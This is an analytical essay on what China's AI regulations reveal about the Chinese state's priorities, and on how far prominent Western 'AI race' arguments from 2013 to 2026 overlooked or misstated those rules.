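Sheehan ranks control of information and political stability first among the goals behind the early rules, followed by AI's effects on ordinary people, and then China's ambition to lead the world in AI. If this ranking is right, we would expect the rules to cover services according to their audience and leave alone systems that have none. We would also expect officials to be strictest about political content, even when that hurts companies.

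*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) offers weak support for the same explanation. It maps which words appear together in Chinese, American and European policy texts, finds *anquan* at the centre of the Chinese network, and concludes that in practice the word means maintaining social order. But word patterns show only what officials write about, not what they would give up for it. *Anquan* also often refers to ordinary cybersecurity, as Sheehan told aiproem.

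A second explanation is that the state puts growth first, within political limits. This is close to Zhang's reading of the rules as a signal to industry. Such a state would set a few firm political limits and regulate lightly elsewhere. It would exempt research, internal business use and exports, and be lenient on matters such as copyright.

The agencies may instead be extending their own power. If so, the CAC would claim authority over as many services as it could, add new procedures and run campaigns whose results it could report to its superiors. It would also resist exemptions, because each one removes something from its control.

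Finally, the state may fear powerful AI in general. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that Xi warned a study session of Party leaders not to let AI "spiral out of control". A state that acted on this fear would regulate models by capability, including models still in the laboratory. It would test for dangerous abilities, stop work if a model failed the tests, and exempt only weak systems.

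| Explanation | Scope | Enforcement | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political control first | Services with a large audience | Strictest on political content | Systems the public never sees |
| Growth first within political limits | As few services as politics allows | Strict on politics, light elsewhere | Research, business use, exports |
| Agencies extending their power | Whatever an agency can claim | Many procedures and visible campaigns | As few as possible |
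| Fear of powerful AI | The most capable models, wherever they are | Tests for dangerous abilities, with power to stop work | Weak models only |
| The record since 2022 | Mainly services that can sway or mobilise the public | Tests mainly of content; mass removal of posts and accounts; small fines | Research, internal use, services offered only abroad |

Of the possible motives, fear of powerful AI has the least support in the regulatory record. The broader data rules do not supply the missing evidence. They can apply to a laboratory's data, but they do not classify or approve AI models as such, as Prabhakar and colleagues note of the 2024 regulations on network data.

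A state that put control first and one that put growth first would both police public chatbots and leave laboratories alone, so the record fits either priority about equally well. The two would differ when control would slow growth, and here the evidence is mixed. The state lets companies publish models that anyone can download and run without the company's filters, which a government that put control above everything would probably have forbidden. But in 2023, when the economy was weak and China's leaders feared falling behind, the CAC kept testing chatbots before launch, although it could have let companies launch and checked the chatbots afterwards. Control seems to come first where a mass Chinese audience is involved, while growth seems to get more weight elsewhere.

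Recent rulings on jobs fit neither explanation neatly. ChinaFile's discussion *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes a man in Hangzhou who supervised the quality of a language model. After an upgrade, his employer argued that AI could do much of his work, offered him a lower-paid job and dismissed him when he refused it. A court found the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation. A state that put growth first would have less reason to make automation expensive, and the case has nothing to do with censorship. The ruling fits Sheehan's second goal, protecting people from AI's effects. One could also call it political control, since unemployed people may protest. But if "control" covers everything that keeps people content, it can explain almost any rule and predicts very little.

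The agencies' ambitions account for some details that the other explanations miss. Sheehan found that some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app because each algorithm needed its own. The CAC also helped put its favoured issues before the Party's Central Committee, which then approved them for regulation. But an agency that only wanted more power would not have willingly exempted research, though the CAC may have given up little by doing so, since research was mainly the science ministry's business.

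Some features of the rules may reflect officials' habits and experience more than the state's priorities. One ChinaFile contributor points out that neither China nor the United States has departed from the way it regulated the internet before AI. The CAC had spent years policing websites when chatbots arrived, and it used the methods it knew.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind about what the state wants. It compares general caution, in which the state worries about every kind of powerful AI, with growth within political limits. The probabilities are invented, and different estimates would give a different answer.

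Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. Each piece of evidence changes them as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | growth within limits) ÷ P(evidence | general caution)

Both kinds of state would very probably adopt the political tests for chatbots. If the probability is 0.95 for each, the odds are multiplied by 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1 and don't change. *Position* (2026) gives some reason to treat the probabilities as equal. It lists Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran among the countries where governments have reportedly intervened in language models or tried to develop their own to suit their political agenda. An authoritarian government wants politically reliable chatbots whatever it thinks about AI catastrophes. Stricter tests wouldn't change the odds either, as long as both kinds of state were equally likely to adopt them.

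The exemption for unreleased models is different. A generally cautious state would probably want to know about a powerful model before its release, so suppose it would write such an exemption with a probability of 0.3. A state that wanted growth within political limits would have every reason to write it, so suppose 0.9. The odds become

1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3

or 3 to 1 for growth within political limits. If these were the only two possibilities, that explanation would now have a probability of 75%.

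The 0.3 figure is the easiest to dispute. Sheehan told aiproem that those behind the frontier worry less about its risks because they expect others to encounter those risks first. In 2023 China's best models were far behind, and even a cautious government might have left its laboratories alone until they caught up. If the figure is 0.6 instead, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

China's lack of a binding test for dangerous capabilities also does not justify multiplying the odds by three again. A state that exempts unreleased models is unlikely to test them for such capabilities, so the second fact adds little evidence to the first. Treating the two as independent would give odds of 9 to 1, which is far too confident.

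Evidence can also point towards a cautious state. Suppose a cautious state would publish something like TC260's latest safety framework with a probability of 0.9, and a growth-focused state with a probability of 0.6. The odds in favour of a growth-focused state would then fall from 3:1 to 2:1. They don't fall further because the framework is advisory, so a growth-focused state could publish it without giving up much.

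Some proposals would reveal more if they became law. According to ChinaFile, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' model AI law would protect laboratory employees who report safety problems. A company that retaliated would face a penalty of at least twelve months' wages. A state mainly interested in growth or political control has little reason to encourage employees to expose their companies' conduct, so adopting this clause would be real evidence of caution. The draft would also require companies that provide agents to let users revoke an agent's authority and shut it down. Adopting this requirement would be weaker evidence, because it could also help sell agents to customers who want to be able to stop them.

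### Can the Party simply ignore its own rules?

According to Sheehan, many foreign commentators dismiss the rules as meaningless because Xi and the Party have unchecked power to disregard what they have written. They are right about the power. In the DiDi case, the CAC opened its review before proposing a rule that clearly covered the situation.

The rules apply mainly to companies, which cannot ignore them. Baidu has to file its chatbot whether or not the Party considers itself bound by any rules. An observer can infer the state's priorities just from what officials make companies do. Selective enforcement even helps, because the rules officials choose to enforce reveal more than a complete list of duties would.

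The objection is much stronger against treating the rules as promises. In Fearon's terms, a rule ties a government's hands only if breaking it would harm the government, and China's leaders face no opposition party or independent press that could punish them for changing course. The exemption for research is evidence of what officials wanted in 2023, but it does not bind them in 2027.

Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* why such evidence goes out of date especially fast with AI. They examine how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but two of the problems they describe apply to any state. In a "power shift", AI makes a state so much stronger that its past behaviour, when others could restrain it, becomes a poor guide to what it will do. In a "type shift", the state's aims change, because new people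 take over or because power changes those already in charge.

China wrote its main AI rules while it was behind the United States and short of advanced chips. If it took the lead, its leaders might regulate laboratories more strictly because they would worry less about falling behind, or less strictly because they had more to gain. It is hard to tell from the present rules which they would choose.

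### Military, security and secret projects

The rules on algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots apply to services for the public, so they do not cover a model that the army trains to choose targets or one that a security agency uses to break into foreign networks. These may be the systems that matter most to the state. One ChinaFile contributor thinks China and the United States are racing most directly in military uses of AI, such as hacking and autonomous weapons, most of which do not exist yet. Another describes Chinese reactions to the American model Mythos as a mix of worry about China's defences and new urgency to build offensive tools.

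The public rules cannot close this gap, so conclusions drawn from them still hold for civilian AI but cannot be assumed to hold beyond it. Even if the Party puts political control first when it regulates chatbots, it may have different priorities for missiles, which do not give information to the public.

The lack of published military rules is hardly evidence of recklessness either, because a government would keep most of these rules secret whether or not it was deeply worried about military AI. Budgets, purchases and international agreements are better evidence. In late 2024, for example, Xi and President Joe Biden issued a joint statement on the need to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The statement was easy to make, but both countries would suffer in an accidental nuclear war, so Farrell and Rabin's reasoning gives some reason to believe it, though it covers only nuclear weapons.

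### Many agencies with different aims

Referring to what "the state" wants can suggest that it has a single set of aims. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview from June 2023, Ding recalls arguing five years earlier that Chinese AI policy was not centralised in this way, because bureaucratic, local and corporate interests conflict. A rule signed by seven agencies may be a compromise that none of them would have chosen.

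One way to distinguish the state's priorities from the CAC's own is to look at what stays the same when the signatories change. When six other agencies joined the CAC in issuing the generative AI rules, the duties on companies became lighter but the political clauses barely changed. Since 2023, according to Sheehan, the National Development and Reform Commission has been listed second on the main AI regulations, and political control has survived that change too. Political control is therefore probably a priority that the agencies share, or that their superiors impose on all of them, not just the CAC's preference.

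Ding's interview, published shortly before the CAC released the final generative AI rules, also provides a small test of whether outsiders can predict policy from such priorities. Ding expected officials to relax the demands on training data but remain concerned about services that could sway or mobilise the public. Ding also thought companies might turn to business customers to avoid that burden. All three predictions came true, at least for some companies. The first was the easiest to make because, as Ding pointed out, Chinese drafts often become milder. Still, disagreements between agencies did not prevent Ding from predicting the outcome.

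### Texts written for foreign readers

Chinese officials know that foreigners read their documents. Sheehan told aiproem that people who hear about China's safety documents often ask whether China is trying to trick them. Critics mentioned in the ChinaFile discussion expect Beijing to use AI talks as a pretext for complaining about export controls.

The suspicion that China regulates to impress foreigners is most plausible for speeches at international conferences and for advisory frameworks, which take little effort to produce, and much less plausible for the binding rules. Sheehan points out that the regulation on recommendation algorithms does not contain the term "artificial intelligence", and that foreign debates about AI governance do not use the term "deep synthesis". A government that wanted to impress foreigners would have chosen more prominent subjects. Chinese policy experts had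 also hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act first, and found it harder to write rules without a foreign model. Sheehan concludes that global leadership in regulation was "nice-to-have" and did not drive the rules.

Some of the cheap talk also has a domestic audience. Xi addressed his warning about AI spiralling out of control to Party officials, who have to act on what he tells them, so misleading them would undermine his own aims. State media then published the warning, so he may have had foreign readers in mind too.

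Sheehan also gauges experts' sincerity in conversation. Someone who can only repeat that humans must control machines has probably not thought much about the problem. It takes effort to learn how a particular test works and what officials would do with the result, so an expert who can explain both is harder to dismiss. Such knowledge is better evidence of the expert's sincerity than of the leadership's, because leaders may not take the expert's advice.

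Foreign readers can also misjudge good evidence. Yarhi-Milo argues that people's biases and their organisations' interests and routines affect which signs of an adversary's intentions they find credible. Political leaders and intelligence agencies in the same country may therefore reach different conclusions. An analyst who has spent years counting China's chips and missiles may pay little attention to a filing procedure for chatbots, however much it costs Chinese companies.

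## Did Western analyses of an AI race overlook these rules?

Some Western analyses of an AI race overlooked China's rules, but fewer than critics of the race idea suggest. These analyses treat AI development as a contest between the United States and China and draw policy conclusions from it. Many people who made them never mentioned China's rules, and in January 2025 President Trump's adviser on AI made a remark that the rules contradict. But most of the best-known race texts don't claim that China would leave AI unregulated. They warn that China is a rival or will become one, which can be true even if it tightly controls its chatbots.

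### Seven texts and what they claim about China

The oldest text in the table is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents a mathematical model. The next is the *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* from the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the US government. The other five come from people in or close to the technology industry: Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI; the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's AI adviser.

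| Text | Date | Binding Chinese AI rules in force | Claim about China | Do the rules contradict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race model | 2013 | None | None | No |
| NSCAI letter | 2021 | None | It aims to lead the world in AI within a decade | No |
| Altman's Senate testimony | May 2023 | Recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis | It could gain if regulation slows American companies | No |
| Andreessen's essay | June 2023 | The same two | It could win global dominance in AI | No |
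| Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* | 2024 | Those two and generative AI | It will wake up to AGI | No |
| Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* | 2024 | The same three | Authoritarian states must not get ahead in powerful AI | No |
| Sacks's post on X | January 2025 | The same three | It would not restrict its companies as America had | Yes, on the most natural reading |

Analysts could only have overlooked rules that existed when they wrote, so the date of each text matters. China's rules can disprove claims about Chinese regulation, but not forecasts of what China's leaders will want in ten years.

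### A race model without countries

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

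The choice of s depends on the number of teams, n, their enmity, e, and the maximum capability, µ. Enmity runs from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is drawn at random from a range whose top is µ. When µ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also runs an extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε ÷ n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

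s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

When two bitter rivals compete (e = 1) and µ = 1, each chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If the two rivals are only half as hostile (e = 0.5), both choose complete safety. If the two bitter rivals know each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%.

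The model contains no claims about China or any other government, so no Chinese rule can contradict it. It does help show what kind of regulation would matter in a race. A company that spends three months teaching its chatbot what to say about Taiwan loses time without making a disaster less likely, so in the model its capability falls and its s stays the same. A binding test for dangerous capabilities could raise s, but China does not have one.

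By the same arithmetic, a team with no competitor has no reason to cut safety. But if it wrongly believes that it faces one bitter rival, it will choose s = 0.5 and accept an even chance of disaster. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Armstrong and colleagues thank for helpful discussions, later became a leading critic of the claim that China is racing towards AGI.

### Warnings from before the rules

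The heads of the NSCAI took seriously China's ambition to lead the world in AI, and called its use of AI at home a "chilling precedent" for individual liberty. The ambition was official policy, and a state can monitor its citizens and also impose strict rules on companies. The commission had some signs that such rules were coming, since the 2017 plan that set the goal of leadership also set a timetable for regulation. But the CAC published its first draft of rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, after the commission had reported.

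The commission's chair, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, went further in an interview that year. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* (2023) quotes his advice to wait until something bad happened before regulating, because "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". His claim was doubtful even before China's binding AI rules came into force. The CAC had forced Toutiao out of app stores for three weeks in 2018, and in 2021 China was cracking down on technology firms.

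American companies were citing China to argue against regulation before China had any AI rules. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told US senators that if they restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, America would fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 a trade association whose members included Google, Amazon and Meta warned that new competition bills would undermine America's technological lead.

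### Altman and Andreessen in 2023

By May 2023, two sets of Chinese rules were in force, and the comment period on the strict draft for generative AI closed that month. Altman nevertheless told the Senate that one danger of regulation was slowing American industry so much that China or someone else made faster progress.

Altman's warning can be true even if China regulates heavily, as long as American rules cause more delay than Chinese ones. He was also not opposing regulation as such, since he proposed licences for the most powerful models at the same hearing. But his warning depends on a comparison between the two countries, and it left out that Chinese chatbots were about to face stricter rules than American ones.

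Andreessen's essay opposed AI safety regulation. Yi-Ling Liu's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (Transformer, 2026) quotes the essay's central claim that the greatest risk of AI is Chinese global dominance. Andreessen also wrote that China treats AI as a means of authoritarian control over its population, and the content rules are evidence that the Party wants such control. But he did not consider that this control also restricts Chinese AI companies, which weakens his case that America must avoid restricting its own.

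### Forecasts about AGI

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI, and called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy to stay ahead of it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes his core claim that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that China can still compete.

China's rules cover services offered to the public but not unreleased models. A government that had not yet recognised the importance of AGI would probably write similar rules, so they are not evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast. A better test is whether China has a large national programme to build AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke (2025), in The Wire China, saw no sign of one a year after the forecast.

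Even if such a programme appears, it may not prove Aschenbrenner right, because American policy could have helped to cause it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. Yi-Ling Liu describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the US government published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

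Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to advanced chips. Authoritarian countries could then share the economic benefits if they became democratic, or face a military strengthened by AI. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* compares the "robust military superiority" he had in mind with a "decisive strategic advantage". Nick Bostrom, one of the three who built the 2013 race model, coined that term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

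Amodei's entente argument depends on what an authoritarian government could do with powerful AI, and hardly at all on how that government regulates chatbots. The content rules even give the argument some support, because a government that makes companies train their models not to criticise it would probably use more capable AI for political control as well. But the rules do not show that China is trying to build powerful AI first, which is part of what makes Amodei's proposal urgent.

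### David Sacks and "Obviously not"

On 27 January 2025, DeepSeek's success wiped about a trillion dollars off American markets, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s AI Czar Says Don’t Panic Despite Tech Stock Bloodbath*. That day Sacks, Trump's AI czar, defended the decision to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI. Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* quotes his post on X, which said the order had "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)"

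If Sacks meant that China would not burden its AI companies with regulation, he was wrong. The Interim Measures had been in force for 17 months when he wrote his post, and DeepSeek, whose success prompted it, had been listed in the algorithm registry since June 2024. Chinese companies had to satisfy officials before they could offer a chatbot to the public, whereas Biden's order did not require American companies to wait for permission.

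Sacks could also have used "the same" to mean only oversight of the most powerful models in development. If so, he was right that China had not done it. Biden's order required companies training the largest models to tell the government about them and share the results of safety tests. China had no such requirement. Its rules did not single out models by computing power, and they exempted models that a company kept to itself.

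The wording favours the broader reading. Sacks was complaining about a burden on companies, and the parenthesis implies that the answer is too obvious to need checking. Few readers unaware of China's filing system would have guessed from it that one existed.

Sacks made a similar argument in July 2026, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, at roughly 40% lower cost. Sacks wrote that the rest of the world would not follow American rules if America bogged itself down. He particularly objected to a push to have federal agencies approve models before release.

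Moonshot already needs approval to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, so requiring prior approval would not put only Americans at a disadvantage. Sacks can therefore no longer use Kimi K3 to show that a country must do without approval procedures to produce a strong model. But Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests. China has no such requirement, and Sacks can still argue that it would not adopt one.

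### The critics' case

In July 2023, Sheehan wrote that international commentators tended either to dismiss China's AI rules as irrelevant or to use them as a political prop. As an example of the second, he cited Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, who called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" and warned against letting China write the rules for AI. Schumer was arguing for American regulation, but politicians on both sides of that debate invoked China. Schumer knew the rules existed, but he treated them as a bid for world leadership and showed little interest in what they required.

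Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) gave the most direct early answer to the race argument in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs* that June, soon after Altman's testimony. They quoted Altman and Schmidt and argued that Chinese developers were already far more restricted than American ones. They described the duty to refute rumours under the deepfake rules and the draft requirement that training data be true. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's language models were not even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine together recall the Tiananmen protests of 1989.

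Their other main argument was that China was years behind. Chinese researchers had told them that the gap in language models was at least two or three years. Of the Chinese models they had studied, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese ones. They compared American anxiety to the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when officials based policy on Soviet advantages that turned out not to exist.

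The first argument has lasted better than the second. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. People who accepted regulation in 2023 only because China was far behind no longer had that reason by early 2025. But China narrowed the gap while its rules were in place, which supports the article's wider claim that well-designed regulation need not obstruct innovation.

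Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke shifted the debate from China's abilities to its aims. They argue that most influential Chinese policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and that the leadership has not made it a national target. They see the race to AGI as one between American companies that use the prospect of Chinese AGI as a justification. They also say American policymakers are told that China has little intention to regulate and hardly discusses the risks, but they do not name anyone who said this. Among the seven texts, only Sacks's remark fits that description, though lobbyists may have said more in private.

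Some of their evidence of Chinese restraint is fairly weak. It includes work on a national AI law that has still not appeared, a 2024 Party resolution that proposed an AI "security oversight system", and a new association of Chinese safety researchers. They do not claim that China's approach is perfect, and they expect the two countries to keep competing.

Yi-Ling Liu's article, which draws on a longer study with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell, traces how American technology companies used the race with China to argue for military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. She points out that China's AI+ plan does not mention AGI and that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state-led AGI project would require. The national computing cloud that Beijing was reportedly exploring in early 2026 could change this. She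 also notes that the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than a single breakthrough.

### How far the rules support the critics

The critics claim both that China regulates AI and that it is not racing to build AGI. The filing system proves the first claim but is weak evidence for the second, because the Interim Measures exempt laboratories that do not offer their models to the Chinese public. An American who had read every article of the Measures could still reasonably worry about what those laboratories were building.

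For the second claim, the critics have to rely on what China's leaders plan and fund. That evidence mostly supports them, but it concerns the state, and companies have their own aims. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and Yi-Ling Liu adds the start-up Zhipu. But Liu says these companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu raised around US$2 billion in several funding rounds and a share sale, while Microsoft alone invested US$13 billion in OpenAI. Liu also finds that Chinese scientists disagree about what AGI would require. Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will be enough and thinks AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world.

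A lack of money limits what a company can do, but the company may still be trying. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. Moonshot's Kimi K3 makes it harder to argue that all the competitors are American, because Moonshot is competing for customers with the best American laboratories regardless of the government's plans. This does not show that Moonshot or the government is seeking world dominance, the stronger race claim, which Ó hÉigeartaigh calls a fiction.

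A defender of the race view could also argue that the rules are part of the race. Abiri cites Angela Huyue Zhang's view that China's AI regulations are "strategically lenient" to avoid holding back domestic firms in global competition. The softening of the 2023 draft fits this view, but the delays officials imposed on chatbots over political answers fit it less well.

The rules refute the claim that China puts no restraints on AI. They also weaken the argument that any American rule would give China the lead, since Chinese companies face regulatory burdens too. They barely affect the case for export controls, because that case depends on what China might do with powerful AI, and chatbot rules are little evidence of that.

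### Why was the evidence missed?

Some people in the West noticed these rules at the time. *Regulate or Compete?*, published in 2023 in a newsletter about AI risk rather than China, cited the algorithm filings and the draft rules on generative AI as evidence that China does not pursue AI leadership at all costs. It also quoted the journalist Ezra Klein, who thought China was "perfectly willing to cripple the development of general A.I." in favour of systems that served the state more reliably. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, reports that Rijul Gupta, chief executive of DeepMedia, told senators not to adopt the regulations that China had put in place, so the senators who heard him knew that such regulations existed.

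Language was not much of an obstacle either. Sheehan noted in 2023 that English translations and analyses of Chinese technology policy often appeared within days of a document's release. By the time Sacks wrote his post, an adviser could have found the main rules in English in a few minutes.

Judging how much a rule matters is harder than knowing that it exists, and takes expertise. Ding says that when China published its 2017 plan, many Western observers assumed that China was already a leader in AI. They noticed the plan's ambition but missed the weaknesses and the promise of regulation. Specialists make mistakes too. Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote that the April 2023 draft would apply to research and development as well as products, a reading that Sun and Zeng dispute. Ding's forecast that officials would soften the draft proved more accurate.

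More expertise would not necessarily have led to different policies. Toner worked at CSET, the Georgetown research centre. According to Yi-Ling Liu, several of the officials behind the Biden administration's controls on chip exports had also worked there or had overlapped with its staff. A centre whose staff read Chinese policy closely thus produced both a leading critic of the race argument against regulation and some of the people who set out to slow China down. These positions are compatible, since someone can know that China regulates chatbots and still not want its army to have the best chips.

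Many officials were also asking who was winning the AI race, a question the rules did little to answer. Sheehan and a colleague, quoted by Yi-Ling Liu, say it is one of the questions they hear most often in Washington. Someone trying to answer it will count chips, models and researchers, and may never look at a registry. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI by restricting hardware, whose supporters gradually came to see China as the main target. In their review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks also find that officials and commentators came to treat AI mainly as a matter of national security.

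Commercial interest better explains why the companies overlooked these rules. According to the *New Yorker*, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 Andreessen's firm paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose a bill on safety testing, arguing that it would let China take the lead. A company that is seeking public money or opposing safety tests has little reason to mention that China tests chatbots before release.

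Companies also tend to draw conclusions from the race that suit their business. Nvidia, which sells chips, calls export controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models, wants tighter controls. Both cite the contest with China, and either could still be sincere or right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares the industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

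Critics also have interests and connections. Transformer's main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic. Yi-Ling Liu names the foundation among the groups that shaped Biden's China policy. She discloses these ties in her article and criticizes both the foundation and Anthropic, which gives some reason to trust her account.

Ignorance of these rules was a reasonable excuse in 2021, but it had become a poor one by 2025. Honest mistakes about a public rule should become rarer as translations and articles accumulate, whereas people have a reason to keep repeating an argument that is useful to them. This suggests that the rules were overlooked out of interest, or at least out of a lack of curiosity about facts that would complicate the argument. It isn't proof in any single case, and nothing Sacks wrote shows whether he knew about the filing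 system. A China specialist could have told him that DeepSeek was in the registry, but this would probably not have kept Biden's order in force, because Trump had revoked it a week before Sacks gave his reason.
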